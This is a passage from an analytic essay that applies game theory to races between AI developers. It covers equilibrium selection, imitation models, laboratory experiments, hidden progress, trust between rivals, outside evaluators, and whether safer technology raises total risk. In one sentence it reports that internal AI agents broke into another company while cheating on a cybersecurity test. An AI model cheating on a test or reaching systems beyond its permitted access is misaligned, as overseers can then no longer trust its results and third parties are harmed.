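This result depends on the developers having little precise information in common. In Morris and Shin's investment example, a project has an uncertain value, and investing and not investing are both equilibria if everyone knows that this value lies between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public forecast, whose error has a standard deviation of τ, and each player also has a private estimate, whose error has a standard deviation of σ. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

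(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If τ is 0.1, the condition holds when σ is at most about 0.034. If the public forecast becomes ten times as precise, private estimates must become about a hundred times as precise to keep the equilibrium unique. If the condition fails, there are several equilibria for some values of the forecast.

Private estimates of the danger lead to a single equilibrium because a developer whose estimate is near the cutoff cannot tell which side of it the other developer's estimate is on. A precise public forecast removes that uncertainty. If a respected panel announced that p is almost certainly 0.29, each developer would know roughly what the other believed about the danger, and either racing or restraint could again become self-fulfilling. Morris and Shin also find that public news affects behaviour more than its information about the payoffs would justify, because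 players use it to predict what others will do.

The argument also needs some levels of danger at which racing is best whatever the rival does, and others at which restraint is. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, restraint becomes risk-dominant at p = 0.4, but racing remains the best reply to a racing rival at every p below 1. It is then still an equilibrium for each side to race whatever its estimate of the danger, so private information no longer rules out multiple equilibria.

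Experiments give the theory some support. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental evidence as strong, citing Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and Elbittar and colleagues (2014). The standard result applies to games of strategic complements, in which a choice becomes more attractive as more players make it. The two-developer game has this property because a + b is positive, but a race in which one developer's speed discourages the others does not.

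### Imitation and occasional mistakes

Evolutionary theories of equilibrium selection do not require players to reason about each other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study populations whose members usually respond to what others have done but sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose 100 developers repeatedly meet in random pairs and play the two-developer game with p = 0.30. Each usually makes the choice that would have been best against the population's play in the previous round. If everyone is racing, about 26 developers must hold back by mistake in the same round to end the race, since the critical belief is 74 per cent. If everyone is holding back, about 74 must race by mistake to start one. When mistakes are rare, 74 at once are far less likely than 26, so over a very long time the population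 holds back in almost every round. At p = 0.26, about 80 mistakes are needed to end a race and only 20 to start one, so the population mostly races in the long run. The long-run outcome changes from racing to restraint at p = 0.279, the same threshold as under risk dominance.

The long run may be very long. If each developer makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the probability that 26 out of 100 do so in the same round is less than one in 10²⁸. Change is faster in some versions of the theory, such as those in which players respond only to a few neighbours, but a shared disaster is a deeper problem. Each racing pair has a 51 per cent chance of causing one, and if it ruined the whole population, the developers would almost certainly not survive long enough to learn anything.

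#### A model of imitation in a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary selection in a model of competition over artificial intelligence. Pairs of players race through development steps. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability r of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Players tend to imitate others who earn more on average.

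When the final prize is large compared with the profits earned along the way, two thresholds follow from simple sums. Measure payoffs per unit of time, and let a safe player's share of the prize be 1 when it meets another safe player. If everyone is unsafe, the race ends s times sooner but each player keeps its share only with probability 1 − r, so each gets s(1 − r). Everyone does better if all are safe when

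r > 1 − 1/s.

To find which behaviour spreads, suppose that a player meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe player gets 1 from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, so it gets 2s(1 − r) and s(1 − r). Safe behaviour spreads when 1 is more than 3s(1 − r), or

r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. In their simulations, unsafe players come to make up most of the population at r = 0.6, while the two safer strategies prevail at r = 0.9.

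The dilemma zone contains two different games. A player who meets a safe rival does better by being safe only if 2s(1 − r) < 1, which means r > 0.67 when s = 1.5. Between 0.33 and 0.67, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe behaviour spreads because it is the only equilibrium. Only between 0.67 and 0.78 are there two equilibria, either of which can result from imitation. A government that merely announced that everyone should be safe might therefore succeed in the upper part of the zone but not in the lower.

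More competitors widen the zone. With five teams, safe behaviour spreads only when r is above 0.94, because each group is more likely to contain an unsafe player who wins.

Han and colleagues find that the two thresholds do not change if a setback also hits safe rivals. But in their model, a setback can only take away what a player has already earned, and a safe player who meets an unsafe one has earned very little. In the two-developer game, the losing developer suffers a loss of L in a disaster, and L may be far more than it could ever have won. So their result is weak evidence that sharing a true catastrophe makes no difference.

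### When a race is already under way

Developers may expect their rivals to keep doing what they have been doing, and so stay in one equilibrium until it disappears. At p = 0.30, the total risk is then 51 per cent if the developers previously had a safer technology and zero if they previously had a more dangerous one. One therefore cannot predict the risk from the payoffs and the current danger alone.

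For L = 1, the theories give these predictions:

| How the developers choose | Danger at which behaviour switches | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 0.25 | 44% |
| Risk dominance, or private estimates with tiny errors | 0.279 | 48% |
| Past behaviour, with danger rising | 0.333 | 56% |
| Past behaviour, with danger falling | 0.25 | 44% |

The highest risk differs by only 12 percentage points between theories, but the choice of theory matters much more in the middle of the region. At p = 0.30, total risk is zero under every theory except the one in which developers continue an existing race.

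An established race also becomes easier to stop as p rises, even while it remains an equilibrium. At p = 0.26, a developer will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 26 per cent at p = 0.30 and 9 per cent at p = 0.32. A modest event, such as a rival cancelling a test, could therefore end a race at p = 0.32 but would have no effect at p = 0.26.

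Past behaviour cannot guide developers in a race that has no precedent, and it is a poor guide when circumstances have changed. If both developers have just seen the same alarming accident, each has reason to doubt that the other will carry on as before. The theory explains why a race might continue, but not how it began or what would be enough to change the developers' behaviour.

### Evidence from the laboratory

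Experiments can test whether people coordinate when a disaster threatens all of them. In the best-known one, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups would reach a collective target if everyone stood to lose by missing it. They used a contribution game, in which nobody gains by finishing first. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six people each received €40, and in each of ten rounds each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it did not, they lost these savings with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

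A fair share of the €120 target was €20 each, and anyone who paid it in a successful group was certain to keep €20. If nobody paid anything, each person could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €4 when it was 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, everyone paying a fair share was therefore an equilibrium, but so was nobody paying, because one person could not reach the target alone. Payoff dominance would select the fair shares, which leave everyone with five times as much.

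Most groups missed the target, and even when the risk was 90 per cent only about half reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high, but that most groups fell short by a small margin. Many had therefore contributed much of what safety required without obtaining it. This result counts against relying on payoff dominance, though groups of six choosing among many possible contributions had a harder task than two developers with one choice each.

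Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports another contribution experiment, in which the fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain to succeed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not change this, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

A variation on the €120 game shows why it matters whether players know the target. If the fund stands at €118 and everyone knows the target is €120, another €2 saves the whole group. If instead the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €90 and €150, another €2 lowers the probability of missing it by only 3.3 percentage points. When each person has €20 left and a 90 per cent risk of losing it if the target is missed, that reduction is worth €0.60 to the person who pays and €3.60 to the group. Paying therefore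 costs each person more than they gain, even though the group benefits, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

This result may not carry over to races. Polborn's game also has an unknown threshold, yet it can have several equilibria, because a player can raise the risk by loosening its restrictions alone but cannot reduce it by tightening them alone. In a contribution game, by contrast, contributing a little less or a little more changes the risk by similar amounts.

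Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. A winner who had always played unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk.

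In a planned comparison of the groups at 60 and 90 per cent, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people played unsafe. This is surprising because, in their simplified version of the game, unsafe play is an equilibrium at 60 per cent, but at 90 per cent the only equilibrium is to start safe and copy the rival.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor of unsafe play. Among people who had played safe in the last round and were level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had played unsafe. People who started unsafe were also more likely to play unsafe later. Both findings fit the idea that expectations keep a race going, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they do not claim that one player's move caused the next. The setback also hit only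 the player who had taken the risk, so an unsafe rival could take the prize but could not cause a disaster for both.

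## What rivals can see and whether they trust each other

In the two-developer game, each developer chooses without seeing what the other does. Suppose instead that B sees A's choice before making its own, with L = 1 as before. At p = 0.3, B holds back if A has held back, since that yields 0.5 instead of 0.4. If A has raced, B races too, since −0.265 is better than −0.3. A therefore gets 0.5 from holding back and −0.265 from racing, so restraint is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same reasoning applies throughout the coexistence region, so observation eliminates the racing equilibrium there. At p = 0.2, however, B races whatever A does, so A races as well. Observation does not make restraint possible where it was impossible before.

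Even a small chance that B will see A's choice can make holding back worthwhile for A. Suppose that B sees the choice with probability q and races if it sees nothing. At p = 0.3, holding back gives A an expected payoff of 0.5q − 0.3(1 − q), which is better than the −0.265 it gets from racing once q exceeds 4.4 per cent. At p = 0.26, q must exceed 10.7 per cent, so the developers need to see less of each other when the technology is more dangerous.

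### Progress that stays hidden until release

In the main model of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop new systems internally and release them after a fixed lag L. A system earns profits and creates risk only once it is released, which is also when the rival learns of it. Both firms have been pacing, so their released systems are exactly at the safety threshold.

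Suppose that one firm secretly switches to full speed. Its rival goes on pacing for a time L, then sees the first of the faster systems and starts to race. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for good because its rival cannot go any faster. With a constant hazard h above the threshold, the secret race is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + h)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β + h)s) ds.

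The first integral covers the period in which the rival still advances at speed g, and the second covers the open race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral is the lasting benefit of the lead. Payoffs count from the release of the first faster system because the firm's current choices can't change its profits before then.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, this becomes

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − exp(−(1.5 + h)L) × 0.5/((1.5 + h)(2 + h)).

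Pacing is worth 0.4, so the secret race does not pay as long as B(L) is at most 0.4. For hazards from 0.5 up to 1, the longest lag that satisfies this condition is

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)]/(1.5 + h).

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Lags at which joint pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | None |
| 0.6 | Up to 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Up to 0.61 |
| 0.95 | Up to 0.87 |
| 1.1 | All |

The limits are the same two hazard cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0, as in the race without a lag. Below 0.5, a firm does better by racing even if its rival responds immediately, so faster disclosure cannot help. At 1.0 and above, a firm does no better by racing ahead even if its rival never responds, because the longest possible secret race is worth only 1/(1.5 + h), at most 0.4. Each firm can then pace regardless of what it sees. Between the cutoffs, only the rival's response makes racing unattractive, and that response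 must come before the lead becomes too valuable. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that races secretly gains a lead of about 0.30, which raises its profits by 36 per cent compared with a level race.

A lag therefore narrows the range of danger in which pacing is possible. With a lag of 0.5, pacing requires a hazard of at least about 0.87 instead of 0.5. A change in the lag can also change total risk while the hazard stays the same. If two firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.9 and the lag grows from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If they race instead, the probability of disaster within two units of time after the first faster release is 83 per cent.

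Shortening the lag does not automatically have the opposite effect, because joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium outcome at every lag, including zero. A firm that slows down alone does not lower the hazard, so two firms that are already racing can continue even after each gains a perfect view of the other's laboratory.

The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, agents that OpenAI was using internally broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If internal systems were as hazardous as released ones, firms would have to keep them on the threshold too. A secret race would then become dangerous before it became profitable, which would multiply its value by a further exp(−hL). In the example, a permanent secret race would no longer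 be worthwhile at any lag if the hazard were 0.5 or more. Secrecy undermines pacing in this model largely because it delays the danger along with the profits.

### A stop that the rival notices late

Secrecy can also hide a firm's restraint from its rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω when news arrives at rate ω. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has just stopped.

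In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1. Since the hazard rate exceeds 0.5, both firms would stop immediately in every equilibrium if they could see each other perfectly. Per unit of current profit, stopping together would be worth 1/0.1, or 10, to each firm, while racing forever is worth 1/0.85, or 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets only 1/1.35, or 0.74, because the danger continues and the rival keeps taking its business.

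If the rival races until it hears the news and then stops, stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18 when ω is 1/15, an average delay of 15 units of time. The rival then has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster, but survival is worth so much more than a permanent race that taking this chance is as good as racing. If news travels more slowly, a firm does better to race against a rival that is waiting for news. Both firms can then wait for ever, in which case a disaster is certain. They may still avoid this, because both stopping immediately, without waiting for news, is also an equilibrium.

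Greater danger makes this trap less likely. With the other values unchanged, a permanent race is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 20λ − 5, where λ is the hazard rate. This minimum is 7 at a hazard of 0.6, 15 at a hazard of 1 and 35 at a hazard of 2. A higher hazard reduces the value of a permanent race more than the value of stopping, because a firm that stops remains in danger only until its rival learns that it has stopped.

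When news travels faster than the critical speed, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium of this example, but a disaster may happen before they do. If the average delay is 14, and one firm stops immediately while the other stops as soon as it hears, the probability of a disaster before the second firm stops is 14/15, or 93 per cent.

Even when news is fast, each firm prefers to stop second, so the two may wait for each other, but rational firms cannot wait long. For large ω, stopping second instead of first raises a firm's payoff by about 7.5/ω, while a joint delay lowers each firm's payoff by 7.5 per unit of time, so a delay of 1/ω would cancel the whole advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the average overshoot beyond the ceiling, the furthest point firms would reach if they saw each other perfectly, shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay. Their proof requires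 that the hazard stays bounded and that a rival's progress keeps reducing profits.

In the example, when the average delay is 0.01, their formula limits the average overshoot to 0.18 and the total risk to 16 per cent. When the average delay is 0.001, the limits are 0.015 and 1.5 per cent. So once detection is fast enough, further improvements reduce the risk gradually, but near the critical speed a small improvement can eliminate an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

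### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow each firm to be either rational or reckless, meaning that it never stops. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, and when news is slow it divides the possible outcomes into three zones:

- With low trust, rational firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
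- With medium trust, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop immediately, but also for them never to stop.
- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first even if a rational rival would wait for news. This limits how likely two rational firms are to race for ever, though the probability need not be zero.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it harder for firms to stop at the same time but easier for one to stop first. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. When news is fast, waiting adds little danger, because the firm can stop soon after its rival does, and waiting protects it from having stopped alone beside a reckless rival. But if one firm has to go first, fast news means a rational rival will follow sooner.

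Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 that a rival is rational, a probability of about 8 per cent. Stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the speed of news, ω, reaches about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between these speeds, rational firms race to certain disaster in every equilibrium. With trust this low, however, the chance that both firms are rational is below 1 per cent. One reckless firm makes disaster certain, so total risk exceeds 99 per cent at any speed of news.

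The same formulas give a much larger effect when firms are less patient and gain almost as much from development as they risk. Suppose the discount rate is 1, the hazard rate is 1, the gain from a firm's own progress is 0.9 and the harm from its rival's progress is 0.5. A joint stop is then worth 1, a permanent race 0.625, and stopping beside a reckless rival 0.4. If trust is 80 per cent, trying to stop together has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The table compares this with the alternatives.

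| Average delay | Waiting for news when a rational rival stops now | Stopping first when a rational rival waits for news | Possible total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 36% or 100% |
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.537 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.903 | 0.640 | 54% if one firm leads |

At an average delay of 1.67, waiting is slightly worse than stopping together, so rational firms can stop immediately. The remaining risk of 36 per cent is the probability that at least one firm is reckless. When the delay falls to 1, waiting becomes better than stopping together, but stopping first is still worth less than the 0.625 from racing. A permanent race is then the only equilibrium, even though there is a 64 per cent chance that both firms are rational. At a delay of 0.4, one firm benefits from stopping first while the other waits. Total risk is then 54 per cent, because a disaster may happen before the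 news arrives. Other equilibria could be worse, since under Fudenberg and Koh's bound two rational firms could race for ever with a probability of up to 56 per cent.

More transparency can therefore raise total risk by 64 percentage points even if the danger and the firms' trustworthiness stay the same. Firms would still need to trust each other even if news reached them instantly. A firm that stopped first would then get a payoff of 1 against a rational rival and 0.4 against a reckless one, so its expected payoff would exceed 0.625 only if trust were above 37.5 per cent.

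The more dangerous the race is, the less the firms need to trust each other to stop together. At an average delay of 1, the trust they need falls from about 83 per cent when the hazard rate is 1 to about 59 per cent when it is 1.2. If trust is 80 per cent, raising the hazard rate from 1 to 1.2 makes an immediate stop possible again, although the permanent race also remains an equilibrium.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

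Rivals may also learn how capable the others are without seeing what they do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, develop the model in their 2022 draft, in which two states give up safety for performance and the one that is behind sometimes wins. A state with a performance lead of k wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

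As in the draft, public knowledge has opposite effects on close and distant rivals. The added danger between close rivals is easiest to calculate for two states that know they are level. If one reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, where η is enmity, so the expected gain is mηsε/4. The cost is an additional risk of ε in the half of cases in which it wins, or ε/2. These balance at

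s = 2/(mη),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level states take no risk when m is 2. At m = 6 they choose a safety level of 0.37, which makes the total risk 63 per cent, and at m = 20 the risk is 89 per cent. If one state is instead 0.8 ahead at m = 6, solving the same conditions for both states gives safety levels of about 0.86 for the leader and 0.29 for the laggard. The leader wins about 80 per cent of the time, and the total risk is only about 25 per cent.

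When capabilities are private, a weak state cuts back on safety because it expects to be behind, even if its rival is just as weak or too strong to catch. It also cannot tell whether a small sacrifice of safety would put it ahead, so a rise in decisiveness changes its behaviour less than it would change the behaviour of states that know they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues compute a case with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, in which public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. A race in which states know no one's capability, not even their own, is never riskier than one with private information.

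Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of a large arsenal of intercontinental missiles. The United States, unable to check, feared that it was far behind and built its own quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this race. But by their own account, the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In their contrasting case, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the race was close and prompted the United States to speed up its own programme. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they cannot establish how decisive a race must be for one to outweigh the other.

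### Capability and conduct

These results do not contradict the finding that observation helps firms to pace. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state's capability is set before it makes its only choice. Knowing a rival's capability helps a state predict how much care the rival will take, but the state cannot respond to what the rival actually does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its past choices of speed, so a firm that sees its rival's capability rise too fast can detect a breach and respond by racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when states can make their behaviour depend on each other's.

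If two rivals must each choose only once, they have the strongest reason to sacrifice safety when they know they are level. But if they can watch and match each other's speed, being level makes restraint easier, because neither can gain a lead by racing. Knowing how advanced a rival is may therefore be harmful without timely information about what the rival is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the deployment lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal progress. In September 2026, AI developers proposed embedding such evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat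 Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive.

METR will publish its assessments of risk, but Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Rivals cannot learn from an assessment that a company's current models are safe whether the company has begun to develop the next ones faster. Evaluators could support an agreement on speed without publishing the sensitive details, since each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs to know only whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed. But they would have to report a breach before the resulting lead became too valuable. In the example, that means within 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6.

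## Whether a safer technology makes the outcome safer

With L = 1 and p = 0.35, both developers in the two-developer game hold back, and there is no disaster. Suppose researchers then discover how to cut p to 0.20 and tell both developers. Racing becomes the only equilibrium. Each attempt is safer than it would have been before the discovery, but total risk rises from zero to 36 per cent because both developers now make an attempt.

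Stafford and colleagues see the same possibility in autonomous weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear the weapons would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Modest progress in reliability could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to field, even though substantial risks remain.

### What the argument assumes

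A safety improvement raises total risk by this route only if four premises hold:

- The danger of a disaster is keeping developers from a riskier course of action.
- The improvement makes that course look safer to them.
- It now looks safe enough for them to take it.
- Even after the improvement, that course is more likely to end in disaster than what they were doing before.

All four premises hold when p falls from 0.35 to 0.20. If p falls from 0.24 to 0.20, the developers were already racing, so danger was not holding them back, and total risk falls from 42 to 36 per cent. If p falls only from 0.35 to 0.34, they keep holding back and total risk stays at zero. If it falls from 0.35 to 0.30, they can still hold back, but racing is also an equilibrium. The last premise always holds in this game because restraint carries no risk, but it can fail in models where cautious developers still run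 some risk.

Developers respond to how safe they think the technology has become. If they wrongly believe that p has fallen to 0.20 when it is still 0.35, they race and total risk is 58 per cent. An improvement they underestimate provokes a weaker response, but researchers can't easily exploit this by working in secret. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that a safety insight usually has no effect until the developer knows about it and applies it.

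A safer technology can also raise total risk without any switch between equilibria. In the growing-prize contest based on *Racing to Ruin*, lowering the initial hazard from 0.4 to 0.2 raises total risk from 63 to 78 per cent, because the firms go further before they stop.

### Risk compensation and moral hazard

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an action has become safer. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, later studies of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, also found a large effect, but many studies in other settings, including some that followed up Peltzman's work, found little or none. This may be partly because drivers can take a long time to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study of only the first years could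 miss the response. The incentives also differ, since a racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, while an ordinary driver gains very little.

Moral hazard can look like risk compensation, but Stafford and colleagues distinguish the two by their cause. Risk compensation follows a fall in the probability that an action causes harm, whereas moral hazard arises when somebody else will bear part of the harm. In the two-developer game, a safety improvement lowers p, while a government's promise to rescue the developers after a disaster lowers L. If p stays at 0.35 and the promise cuts L from 1 to 0.4, racing becomes the only equilibrium and total risk rises from zero to 58 per cent. The promise does not directly offset this increase, because each attempt is as dangerous as before. A safety improvement makes any attempt less dangerous, which could offset the risk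 from extra racing, so its overall effect is harder to predict.

### Waiting for a safer version

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can make a technology safer by waiting until it understands the technology better. Two states compete to be the first to deploy the technology successfully, which gives the winner a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of each period in which nobody has won or caused a disaster, a state below level 3 moves up one level with a fixed probability. Each state can see the other's level.

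In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology whose capability is no higher than the state's knowledge level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without any risk of disaster or failure. At lower levels, the most capable version available to a state causes a disaster with probability δ₀, which is the danger in this model. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a version of capability 1, which it understands better and which causes a disaster with the smaller probability δ₁. A state at level 1 has no safer version, so it must either run the risk δ₀ or wait.

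A state might accept more danger because a more capable version is less likely to fail harmlessly, and the state with the more capable version goes first. Its rival gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If both states deploy equally capable versions, chance decides which goes first. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, both get −1.

#### A tie at level 2

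In the paper's two graphs of total risk against danger, δ₁ is 5 per cent. The weaker version fails harmlessly half the time and the most capable one 5 per cent of the time, and a state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level each period. Stafford and colleagues use these values mainly for a race with a leader and a laggard. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use the same rules to get exact figures for two states that are both at level 2.

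If both deploy the weaker version, the state that goes first causes a disaster with probability 0.05, and the other gets a turn half the time, so the probability of disaster in that period is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Both attempts fail harmlessly with probability 0.25, and then both states remain at level 2 with probability 0.75², or 0.5625. Once either reaches level 3, the race ends safely. Total risk R therefore satisfies

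R = 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.5625 × R,

which gives 8.7 per cent. If both deploy the most capable version, the same reasoning gives about 1.05 times δ₀.

Suppose enmity is 0.3 and both states are using the weaker version. Each expects a payoff of −0.224. A state that switches alone to the most capable version goes first and expects −δ₀ − 0.014, where the last term accounts for the small chance that its attempt fails and its rival gets a turn. It therefore stays with the weaker version only if δ₀ is at least 21 per cent. If enmity is 0.6, the two payoffs are −0.361 and −δ₀ − 0.024, and the state stays with the weaker version only if δ₀ is at least 34 per cent.

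Like the paper's graphs, the table shows total risk in the safest equilibrium.

| Danger of the most capable version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

An improvement that cuts danger from 30 to 20 per cent raises total risk by 12 percentage points when enmity is low and lowers it by more than 10 when enmity is high. At 30 per cent, states with low enmity still use the weaker version, and the improvement leads them to abandon it. States with high enmity have already abandoned it because defeat is so bad for them, so the improvement cannot make them less cautious.

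Stafford and colleagues find this pattern more generally. Once the technology is safe enough, the states always deploy the most capable version, and every further improvement in safety lowers total risk. When enmity is higher, this point comes at a lower level of safety. In the table's example, it comes when danger falls below 34 per cent if enmity is 0.6, and below 21 per cent if enmity is 0.3.

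At either level of enmity, danger must still fall to 8.3 per cent to undo the earlier harm and return total risk to 8.7 per cent. High enmity is not an advantage either, since total risk in the table is never lower at high enmity than at low enmity.

The rise in risk does not depend on reporting the safest equilibrium. When danger falls below 21 per cent at low enmity, mutual use of the weaker version stops being an equilibrium, so the states can't both keep using it. Mutual use of the most capable version, however, is an equilibrium at every level of danger in the table. If danger later rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the states could both return to the weaker version, but neither would have a reason to switch alone. A temporary fall in danger could therefore leave risk permanently higher.

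Stafford and colleagues report that their result still holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge makes the technology completely safe, and when more than two states compete.

#### Making the weaker version safer

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states use it instead of the most capable one. In the example, with an enmity of 0.3 and danger at 20 per cent, the states deploy the most capable version. If researchers cut δ₁ from 5 to 4 per cent, it becomes an equilibrium for both states to use the weaker version, and total risk can fall from 21 to 7 per cent. The states would still have to coordinate, because neither would want to switch alone.

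The same research can backfire if both states are waiting. While both wait, each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so waiting is worth −0.15 at an enmity of 0.3. A state that instead tries the weaker version once has an expected payoff of −δ₁ − 0.075, which is worse than waiting when δ₁ is 8 per cent but better when it is 5 per cent. If the most capable version has a danger of 25 per cent, too high for either state to use it, cutting δ₁ from 8 to 5 per cent ends the equilibrium in which both wait. The safest remaining equilibrium raises total risk from zero to 8.7 per cent. A researcher who aims safety work at the less powerful version would therefore also need to know whether the states would otherwise use something more dangerous or nothing at all.

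#### Helping a laggard to learn

Sharing knowledge with a laggard is another way to make its technology safer. A laggard that reaches level 2 can deploy a version of capability 1 with risk δ₁ instead of δ₀. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard tends to deploy its dangerous version when enmity is high and that version has a good chance of success. In that case, total risk falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is low or the laggard's version is too weak, the laggard waits, and catching up can raise total risk because both states then deploy.

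They describe the gambler as a frustrated laggard, like a runner far enough behind to be tempted by a short cut but close enough for it to work. They warn against concluding that other countries should try to widen or close the gap between great powers, since it may be better to reduce the enmity itself.

### Lower hazard compared with faster safety progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's race, researchers can improve safety either by lowering the hazard rate that firms face above the safety threshold or by making the threshold rise faster, so that firms can advance further without facing any hazard. Suppose again that α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, that the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9, and that both firms start on the threshold. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria. The table compares cutting the hazard to 0.4 with raising g to 0.6.

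| | Starting values | Lower hazard | Faster safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate above the threshold | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Speed of the threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower and upper cutoffs | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Profiles that are equilibria | Racing and pacing | Racing | Pacing |
| Value of racing | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.345 |
| Value of pacing | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.417 |
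| Disaster by date 2 if both race | 83% | 55% | 83% |

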